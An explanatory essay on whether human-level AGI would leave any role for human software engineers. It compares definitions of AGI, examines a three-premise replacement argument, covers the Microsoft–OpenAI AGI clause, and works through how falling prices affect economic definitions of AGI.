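# Whether human-level AGI leaves any role for human software engineers

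## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad abilities at or above some human standard, though researchers and companies disagree about which standard. Software engineers design, write, test and maintain computer programs. AI already writes nearly all the code at some companies, and if an AGI could also do the rest of the job, there may at first seem to be nothing left for human engineers to do. Whether they would still have a role depends partly on what AGI can do and partly on why people employ other people.

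In February 2026 a user of the social network X asked Boris Cherny why the AI company Anthropic needed engineers if its model, Claude, was producing the code. Cherny created Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on Claude. Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs, had recently told a Cisco conference that for most of the company's products it was "effectively 100% just Claude writing". Yet ITPro, in *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'*, found that Anthropic had 24 open roles in product engineering and design and another 26 in infrastructure.

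Cherny answered that somebody has to "prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams" and decide what to build next. He added that "great engineers are more important than ever". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the answer on his blog on 14 February.

Cherny was describing the situation in February 2026. A few weeks earlier, at Davos, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had guessed that within six to twelve months the model might be doing "most, maybe all, of what software engineers do end-to-end". When another user questioned the logic of still needing engineers, Cherny replied, by ITPro's account, that "Dario is talking about what's next". His original answer lists jobs that Claude was not yet doing alone, and does not rule out a machine that talks to customers or decides what to build.

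In May, Cherny gave a longer answer in an interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. By then Claude Code had been writing all of its own code for more than six months, but typing code had only ever taken up about half of Cherny's day. He spent the rest talking to users, debugging, planning and thinking through how something works. He also objected to how people quoted him, explaining that coding was "solved" for the kind he did himself, on fairly new and simple codebases (all the code behind a product). The model still made mistakes on the very large and complicated codebases of customers such as NASA. His own team was "constantly bottlenecked on good engineers". He expected the title "software engineer" to start disappearing within the year, but also expected that in three years a hundred times as many people would be writing code or using agents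 to write it.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, where programmers type commands. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny told a conference in June that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he managed tens of thousands. Claude Code now had subagents, copies of Claude that the user no longer prompted directly. A second Fortune (2026) article that week quoted him on waking up to find code changes that Claude had thought of and tested. So within four months, Claude had started to take over two of the four items on the February list, prompting and deciding what to build.

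That is one man's account of his own team, and his employer sells the tool. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the whole company, though it is still the same unusual company. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had come to limit what the agents could get done. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by taking up "meta-work", building tools to make the agents' activity visible and monitoring it.

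Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects the study to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s, when computers were taking control of safety-critical systems. Its central idea is that new automation gives people different work, some of it new, rather than just less work. This is a good reason to distrust any fixed list of an engineer's tasks, including Cherny's, but a weaker reason to expect the new tasks to stay with people. The automation of the 1980s could do only what it was designed to do, so any new work fell to the human operators, whereas a machine that could do any cognitive task could also do the meta-work.

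### Where the term AGI comes from

The term AGI included the idea of replacing people from its earliest known use. Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could "replace human brains in tasks" from running a factory to planning a battle. Gubrud also doubted that machines would stay level with people for long. A machine that reasons as well as a person does not get tired, has direct access to databases and fast calculation, and does not need twenty years of education for each new copy. A machine that matched human intelligence would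 therefore probably exceed human capability.

AI researchers arrived at the phrase separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel emailed friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the research institute MIRI, he objected to the working title because narrow AI, which does one kind of thing, is real AI too. He also had reservations about "general", since every actual system is better at some problems than at others.

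Goertzel contrasted general intelligence with narrow intelligence, and treated the human level as only a rough marker on the way to higher levels. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By his standard, AGI arrived years ago with those models. Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

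Replacing engineers requires AGI closer to Gubrud's definition than to Agüera y Arcas's, because a system that can attempt any task but does most of them badly wouldn't put anyone out of work.

Developers usually measure how good a system is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems with each other or with people. In ARC-AGI, which François Chollet released in 2019, the system sees a few example grids of coloured squares and has to complete a new grid that follows the same pattern. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares such tests to student exams and quotes David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, who warns that even passing the bar exam guarantees little about expert work in messy conditions. Unlike students answering exam questions with known answers, people at work often have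 to find out first what the problem is and whether anyone can solve it.

### The replacement argument

The reasoning behind the question to Cherny fits into three premises.

1. An AGI can do any cognitive task as well as a human.
2. Building software consists wholly of cognitive tasks.
3. Whoever can have a machine do all of a worker's tasks has no need of the worker.

The first two premises imply that an AGI can do everything involved in building software as well as a human can. Together with the third, they imply that whoever has an AGI has no need of human engineers. This is the replacement argument. It is nearly valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion should be able to identify the premise they reject. The one gap is between "can do" in premise 1 and "can have a machine do" in premise 3. A machine may be able to do a job but be too expensive for a particular employer, or unavailable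 because it is being used elsewhere.

Premise 1 is true by definition under some definitions of AGI, in which case the dispute moves to whether a given system counts as AGI. "As well as a human" also does not specify which human, and a recent graduate is a very different standard from someone who has maintained a bank's payment system for twenty years.

Cherny's list is a useful test of premise 2. Prompting, coordinating and planning are plainly cognitive. Talking to customers mostly is too, although customers may care whether they are talking to a person, which has little to do with how well anybody performs the task. His February answer therefore shows that Claude did not satisfy premise 1 at that date, but it is hardly an objection to the argument. To object to the argument, he would have had to list a task that no machine could take over, however capable it became, or give a reason to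 keep the person after the machine had taken over every task.

A reason of that second kind would count against premise 3, which is a claim about employers. Employers keep people for more than one reason, so whether the premise holds depends on what "need" means. The premise is easy to overlook because it sounds like common sense.

People also run the argument backwards, reasoning that AGI has not arrived because companies still hire engineers, whom they would not need if it had. This version depends on premises 2 and 3 as heavily as the forward one. It also assumes that employers promptly cut jobs they no longer need, and large organisations are slow. If premise 3 is false, an AGI and a full engineering department can coexist, and the vacancies at Anthropic are no evidence either way. Someone who believes that companies will always want a human to answer for their software therefore cannot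 also cite engineers' jobs as proof that AGI is still to come. The backward argument is a tempting reply to the executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, especially as neither Greg Brockman of OpenAI nor Jensen Huang of Nvidia offered a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out.

### Three senses of "role"

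"No need of the worker" can mean at least three things, and "role" is ambiguous in the same way.

A person may have a role because they can still improve the result. As of February 2026, Cherny had not edited a line of code by hand since November, but he still checked what Claude wrote (Fortune, 2026). He had a role of this kind because any fault he caught made the product better.

A person may also be worth paying, which depends on whether their work brings in more than it costs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company now hires more people with long experience because the "returns on intuition" have risen, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. An experienced researcher once needed a large team to run experiments, and Claude now does much of that team's work. A bright graduate might still contribute something, but not enough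 to be hired.

In the remaining sense, engineers have a role because a law or somebody's choice requires a person, regardless of what that person adds. If a regulator lets a hospital run a new program only after a named engineer has signed for it, the hospital needs the signature even if the engineer finds nothing to correct. Someone can also choose to have a person do the work when no law requires it. Cherny has a Claude routine that gathers users' complaints from social networks every thirty minutes. When Platformer's interviewer asked whether he would automate his dealings with users if he could, he said he had, "but I prefer to do it myself".

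An engineer can improve an AGI's software and still not be worth paying. For example, an engineer who costs $100 an hour might check one change an hour and find a fault that the AGI missed in one change out of 200. If such a fault would cost the company $5,000, an hour of checking saves $25 on average, so the company loses $75 an hour by employing the engineer. If the fault would cost $50,000, the same hour saves $250 and the company should keep paying the engineer, even though the AGI is equally capable in both cases.

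An engineer could also be worth hiring without adding anything an AGI couldn't supply. The AGI might match the engineer at everything but cost $150 for work the engineer does for $100. Farm horses were once in roughly this position. Cherny told Platformer that about seventy years passed between the invention of the tractor and the point when American farms had more tractors than horses. This was partly because an early tractor might manage wheat but not corn, and partly because horses were often cheaper, though they eventually lost both advantages.

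Premise 3 is thus three different claims, depending on what "need" means. If it means that a person could still improve the result, the premise is plausible for a machine that outdoes every engineer at everything. It is less plausible for one that only equals them, because two equally good checkers may miss different faults. If "need" means that a person is worth paying, the premise depends on prices, which are not covered in premises 1 and 2. If it means that a law or a customer requires a human, the premise is false wherever such a requirement exists. A more capable machine won't change that, although a change in the law might.

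The argument can therefore succeed for one sense of "role" and fail for another, and the two Anthropic executives could both be right, even about the same date. Amodei forecast which tasks the model would do. Cherny was talking about who is worth hiring when he called great engineers "more important than ever". A model could take over most of an engineer's tasks while the few that remained became worth more than the whole job had been.

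## Which humans and which tasks "human-level" refers to

Under Premise 1 of the replacement argument, an AGI can do any cognitive task as well as a human. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that phrases like this leave at least three parameters unstated: which humans, which tasks, and "under what conditions of access and effort". Changing any of these can change whether a system counts as human-level.

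The choice of humans matters a lot for software because few people can program. Most estimates of the number of software developers in the world fall between 25 and 50 million, out of more than five and a half billion adults, so fewer than one adult in a hundred programs for a living. Including students, hobbyists and scientists who write occasional scripts raises the share who can program, but nowhere near to half, so the median adult can't write a working program.

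A machine that matched the median adult at every cognitive task could hold a conversation, follow a film and plan a week's meals, but it couldn't write a payroll program, because the median adult can't. Premise 1 would be true of this machine on an ordinary reading of "as well as a human", yet a company that owned it would need as many engineers as before. Nobody expects to build an AGI like this, since current models already program far better than most adults. But the example shows that "human-level" does not by itself include the ability to build software.

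Raising the standard to a well-educated adult doesn't help much, as most graduates can't program either. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, a post from early 2026, objects to comparisons with randomly chosen people because employers hire people who specialise in the job. So premise 1 of the replacement argument needs to refer to engineers and specify which ones. If the machine only matches a recent graduate, there is still room for the experienced people whom Anthropic now prefers to hire. Even if it matches the median engineer, half the profession is still better than it is.

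A definition of "human-level" also needs to specify which tasks count. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Todd quotes, defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". An AI could easily meet that definition and still be worse than people at the work of one profession, such as software engineering. Most definitions leave out physical tasks, but this makes little difference to an argument about software engineers, who work at a screen.

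Conditions include time, tools and the chance to learn. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both fixes are correct. Tools can matter even more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one reasoning test with the organisers' harness, the software that connects a model to its task, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026).

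Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, leave open whether the humans in a comparison should have tools, including AI tools. They suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. In software, a machine could be compared with an engineer who has only a text editor or with one who directs agents. An employer in 2026 is choosing between agents alone and agents with an engineer, so the second comparison is the relevant one for jobs. A machine could easily beat the unaided engineer and still do worse than an engineer who uses it.

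Whether a machine matches a human engineer also depends on how long each has had to learn the job. An engineer who joins a bank may need months to understand its payment system, and colleagues allow for that. A comparison on the first day therefore favours a machine trained on every public programming manual, while one made after a year favours whichever has retained more of what it learned on the job.

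### Percentiles of skilled adults

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. To reach a given level of AGI, a system needs the performance shown below on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

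| Level of AGI | Performance required | Meaning for programming, if it is among the tasks the system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | About as good as someone who never learned to program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | At least as good as half the adults who can program |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | At least as good as nine in ten of them |
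| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | At least as good as 99 in 100 of them |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Better than every programmer |

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so it doesn't matter that the median adult can't program. Even so, a Competent AGI need not be a capable software engineer. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, and software could be among the tasks the system fails. A critic can show that a system is not an AGI by finding a task "that people can typically do" and the system can't, but people typically can't program, so failing at it would hardly count.

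Who counts as skilled is also somewhat unclear. For English writing, the paper's example, the comparison group is literate, fluent adults, not professional writers. The equivalent group for programming would include students and hobbyists, so its median skill would presumably be lower than that of professional programmers. A machine could then be at the 50th percentile of "skilled adults" and still be worse than an ordinary working engineer.

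We can infer little about what is likely from these gaps in what the definition guarantees. In September 2023 the same paper already rated language models as Competent at simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. A system capable enough overall to be an Expert AGI would very probably program well too.

The framework also separates what a system can do from what people let it do. A system counts as an AGI once it has shown the ability, whether or not anyone uses it, and its owners may choose among six levels of autonomy. Morris and colleagues think an Expert AGI would probably make it possible for the AI to lead while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some sub-tasks. They expect full autonomy to require an Exceptional AGI or better. They also link job displacement to Expert AGI, so on their account many people could lose work to a system that a person still guides.

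The September 2025 revision of the paper renames level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and still lists no general system above Emerging. The larger change came in March 2026, when Burnell and colleagues, including three of the original authors, proposed a way to measure progress. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and place a system on the range of human scores for each. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas in 2023 the company compared machines with skilled adults.

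This makes the standard for programming much lower. Suppose the sample has 1,000 people, ten of whom program for a living. A system at the median matches someone who can't program. A system at the 99th percentile beats 990 people, which on a programming task puts it about level with the weakest of the ten professionals. A real profile would show programming ability even less precisely, because it gives one score per faculty, and writing code is a small part of a faculty that also covers speech and mouse movements. Burnell and colleagues warn that no sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual work.

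### The well-educated adult

Another group of researchers took their standard from tests of human intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. It yields ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

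- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues left programming out of their list of domains because they wanted to measure cognitive abilities rather than "specialized economically valuable know-how", and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A system that scores 100% would match a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than most people with a degree could manage. That person might be a historian who has never programmed. A system that meets the definition is therefore not necessarily an able software engineer, though it could probably train as one.

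In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for a system that makes human labour obsolete by doing almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Those who make the replacement argument in effect assume that an AGI is already a Replacement AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the two, and allow that some of the other kinds of AI on their list could arrive before or after AGI.

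Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine points out of ten for general knowledge, seven for reasoning and zero for storing new memories. The zero matters for software, where programmers work around the weakness by loading an entire codebase into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

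The 57% score is still in use, although OpenAI has since released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The project site of Hendrycks and colleagues presents GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its machine scores from their original table. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 would do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

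### The ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence" and thinks it is the wrong thing to measure. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors (what it brings with it before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how different the tasks are from anything it has practised).

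Suppose two systems learn to write equally good programs in a new programming language, one from the manual and twenty exercises and the other from ten million examples. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, even though a customer could not tell their programs apart. Chollet applies the same idea to AGI, which he defines as a system that can "efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data".

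An AGI under this definition might know no programming when first switched on, though it would be a very good trainee. The definition also excludes some machines that could take an engineer's job, such as one that programs superbly after vast amounts of training but has little ability to learn anything unfamiliar. Employers pay for skill regardless of how efficiently a worker acquired it, and if most software resembles existing software, such a machine could do most of the work.

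Still, learning efficiency matters whenever an engineer works on something new, and large, old codebases are full of conventions that no public text explains. Cherny conceded that Claude still made mistakes on the codebases of customers such as NASA, and unfamiliar conventions may have caused some of them. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. Someone hiring an engineer would probably agree, and would also want evidence of existing skill.

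### Uneven abilities

These differences matter because a system can meet some definitions well before others. AI abilities are usually described as "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and very poor at others. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work.

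Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI progress is fast where training data and measures of success are plentiful and slow where they are scarce. Their "dark matter" is the set of brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Programming seems well supplied with both data and measures of success, since there is a huge amount of public code and automatic tests can check it. But the code rarely records why programmers rejected the alternatives. If Mineault and Griffiths are right, AI is likely to be weak at the parts of an engineer's job that leave little record.

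A system can therefore beat every engineer at coding and still not be an AGI. The test battery that Hendrycks and colleagues use includes keeping a musical beat, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A machine that wrote perfect software but could not hear or speak would lose all ten points for auditory processing, and no employer would keep an engineer on for that reason. The argument that engineers are safe until AGI arrives relies on a threshold that a machine may miss for reasons unrelated to software.

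The opposite case is a system that passes on average but fails at one task the job needs. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. As an engineer, it might solve any problem it is given, yet repeat next month the mistake that brought the service down this month. The average hides this because high scores in some domains offset a low score in another, but writing code faster doesn't make up for forgetting the customer's requirements.

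A system is even harder to work with when nobody can predict its weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change in wording or formatting can flip the result. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A model that is very good on average can therefore be hard to use productively, because its users can't tell whether it will help or hurt on a given task, and as long as that remains true, somebody has to find the holes.

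Human engineers are also uneven in ability, which is a reason not to require a human-level system to be good at every task. If ability at ten tasks were unrelated, only one engineer in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share is higher, but a system that was average at every part of the job would still be unusually well-rounded. Companies combine engineers with different strengths on a team, and they can do the same with a machine, keeping people for the work it does badly. The number of engineers they keep would depend on how much of that work there is, so it would not show whether the machine qualifies as AGI.

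### Whether the term is still useful

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, wants to retire the term "AGI", mainly because of jaggedness. She compares AGI to a cloud, which is easy enough to point at from a distance. In the early 2000s, everyone understood that "general" meant unlike the narrow programs of the day. The best current systems are inside the cloud, since they exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. By early 2026, serious people had announced the arrival of AGI at least three times, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

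Toner recommends naming the milestone that matters and why it matters. For the worry about permanent mass job loss, she suggests "AI that is as adaptable as humans". This phrase suits the question about engineers better than "AGI" does, because a machine that adapted to any new task as readily as a person could also do whatever work engineers took up next. The phrase still leaves open which humans she means and how long the machine has to adapt.

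Todd also prefers precise milestones, but he argues that the human level is more than an arbitrary line. Below it, AI is a tool that makes people more productive. A system that could do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce, and the economy might behave quite differently. He worries that calling today's models AGI makes that prospect seem less significant, because people would think AGI had already arrived and changed little. The jaggedness objection also has less force against the strictest definitions. "At least as good as the best expert at every cognitive task" is clear regardless of the order in which AI gains those abilities, though a system that meets this definition may arrive long after the first engineers have lost their jobs.

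Better definitions would settle only part of the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 69 years later, in 2116. But Sarma and colleagues find that even when people share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data, they often reach very different conclusions.

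Aguilera Briones argues for keeping the word for a different reason, that companies, investors and regulators will go on acting on it. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under the Levels of AGI, the ten-domain test or Chollet's learning standard. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The claim is appealing because it takes the phrase "well-educated adult" from a demanding test but requires better performance on only "many" tasks.

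He concludes that institutions should govern the term and ask who wrote any given definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and others might score them differently, but the verdicts conflict mainly because the definitions measure different things.

His questions are useful when someone announces that AGI has arrived. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared GPT-6 Astra a "competent AGI" under the research firm's own definition, which at that stage requires a system to work within one domain under close supervision. Google DeepMind's definition of Competent AGI requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The difference matters to engineers because Forrester's version needs a human supervisor.

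One of the more precise milestones Todd lists is the "Automated Coder", from the forecasting group AI Futures. It is a system that can do all the coding for a project to build AGI, "replacing the project's entire software engineering staff". This definition makes clear which humans and which tasks it refers to, but it equates doing all the coding with replacing the staff, even though engineers also do other work.

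## Definitions of AGI by economic effect

AI Futures defined the Automated Coder by the staff it would replace. Some definitions of AGI similarly refer to the jobs a machine could do or the money it could earn. If AGI means a machine that outperforms people at paid work, engineers may seem redundant by definition as soon as it arrives.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His sample list of jobs, reproduced by the Foresight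 Institute, includes roofer's helper, marriage counsellor and "Computer Programmer".

A machine that passed the whole test could do a programmer's job, which many ability-based definitions don't guarantee. Passing only part of the test doesn't guarantee this. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, took his examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs. A system that could do 1,400 of 1,500 jobs would score 93%, but programming could be among the 100 it couldn't do.

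The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike Nilsson's test, it weights work by value instead of counting jobs, and it requires machines to do better than people, where Nilsson asked only for acceptable work. "Highly autonomous" also seems to exclude a system that needs an engineer to direct it at every step. The definition isn't limited to cognitive work, although people often quote it as if it were.

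### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, for several years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. "Most economically valuable work" is too vague a definition for such a contract. In December 2024, The Information reported a more definite test, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

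This threshold is almost no guide to whether engineers keep their jobs. Suppose OpenAI sold a coding assistant to 25 million programmers for $1,000 a year each and kept half of that as profit. It would make $12.5 billion a year and reach $100 billion in eight years, but only because the programmers still had work. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) also ask whether an AI must create new economic value itself to "generate" profit, or whether it is enough for a product's income to exceed its costs. They add that such a threshold may reward companies for delaying declaring AGI or for being vague about their systems' abilities.

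Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025). Under new terms the two companies announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever was earlier.

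In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, also posted on Microsoft's blog, that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They didn't publish the definition. They then changed their terms again. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, including a licence that still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Quartz (2026) put the percentage at 20%, citing a CNBC source, and concluded that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI before working out what it owes.

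Willison took the April wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That is probably right for the financial terms and the licence to models and products, since none of the terms announced in April, the latest the companies have published, depends on AGI. But the announcement doesn't mention the expert panel or the rights to research methods, so AGI might still matter for those.

The charter's definition is still on OpenAI's website, but the company now puts less weight on a single threshold. Euronews (2026) compared the charter with principles OpenAI released in April 2026, in which society has to contend with "each successive level of AI capability".

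### Why "most" work need not include engineers' work

Software engineers earn at most a few per cent of all wages in a large economy. So, as with the definitions by ability, a machine could meet the charter's standard by outperforming people at 90% of paid work, measured by value, and still be unable to do an engineer's job.

The opposite case, in which AI takes over all of software engineering before it qualifies as AGI, is more realistic because AI became good at programming early. If physical work counts, as the charter's wording suggests, the gap could be years, because a system would also have to outperform many nurses, cooks and builders to qualify.

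Other economic definitions set the share more exactly. Fletcher and Khan describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes the test for a given job if an employer sees it do the work and decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by the money they involve, Mann would call it "transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI. At that threshold, half of the money would still be in jobs for which AI had not passed. The economist Pascual Restrepo sets the share at 100%, defining AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing resources.

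"Most" is also compatible with people keeping part of a single job. OpenAI expects them to, and says their role will become more important as AI becomes more capable, because they will set direction and decide "what is worth doing". OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this, since it sells AI to employers and their staff. But the claim is consistent with the charter, because an AI could do most of the valuable work in an engineer's job while a person decided what the software was for.

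### How falling prices change the answer

Judging whether AI does most of the valuable work requires a measure of value. The usual measure is what people pay, but AI changes the prices.

Suppose a software project costs $100,000, and coding accounts for 60% of that. AI then takes over all the coding at one-twentieth of the cost, while the company builds the same software and pays the same for everything else.

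| Part of the project | Cost before AI | Share before | Cost after AI | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | $60,000 | 60% | $3,000 | 7% |
| Everything else | $40,000 | 40% | $40,000 | 93% |
| Total | $100,000 | 100% | $43,000 | 100% |

AI does 60% of the project's work by value at the old prices and 7% at the new prices. The AI, the software and the people doing the rest of the work are the same in both calculations. Whether the project supports a claim that AGI has arrived therefore depends on which year's prices the claimant uses.

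If the price of coding fell by just a third, to $40,000, AI would be doing exactly half of the work, measured at current prices. With any further fall, AI would be doing less than half.

Suppose AI also takes over half of the other work on the project, and does everything it takes on at a twentieth of the human cost. It is then doing 80% of the project, measured at the old prices. But its part now costs $4,000 and the people's part costs $20,000, so people still account for 83% of current spending. AI's share of current spending passes one half only when it has taken over more than 95% of the original work. Anyone who judged by current prices would therefore report that people did most of the valuable work until there was hardly any human work left.

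This arithmetic assumes that companies buy the same amount of software when it gets cheaper, but they may buy more. If the company in the table commissioned ten identical projects instead of one, coding would still be 7% of its spending, but the company would need ten times as much of everything else. If it increased only the amount of coding, it would have to buy more than 13 times as much before coding again made up half of the cost.

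One way around the problem is to fix the list of tasks and the year in advance. The 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers reported in *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* did both. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks came from O\*NET, a database of what people do in current occupations. Because the survey counted tasks, a fall in the price of coding doesn't change the result.

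A list of tasks from 2019 goes out of date. Engineers at Anthropic now build tools to monitor thousands of agents, which is work that hardly existed that year. A machine could pass on the 2019 list while engineers were still busy with tasks that are not on it. Showing that engineers had nothing left to do would require a list that is continually updated.

### Better, cheaper, or both

The charter requires AGI to outperform people but sets no limit on its cost. A system might take an hour to fix a fault that would take an engineer a day, but its computing might cost so much that most companies would still give the job to the engineer.

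Todd takes OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for nearly every job. This reading makes cost part of the definition, since employers consider salary as well as the work. Todd states the cost condition explicitly when he lists the kinds of AI he thinks matter most, which include AI that can do most important remote work "for the same or lower cost as a skilled human". This is a reasonable interpretation of OpenAI's charter, but the charter's definition doesn't mention cost.

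Engineers can also lose work to a machine that doesn't outperform them. A café owner might pay $20 a month for a tool that builds a passable website, instead of $5,000 to a freelancer who would build a better one. The freelancer would lose the commission even though the tool fails the charter's "outperform" standard at this task. Outperforming engineers is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to displace them.

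### Being able to replace people and replacing them

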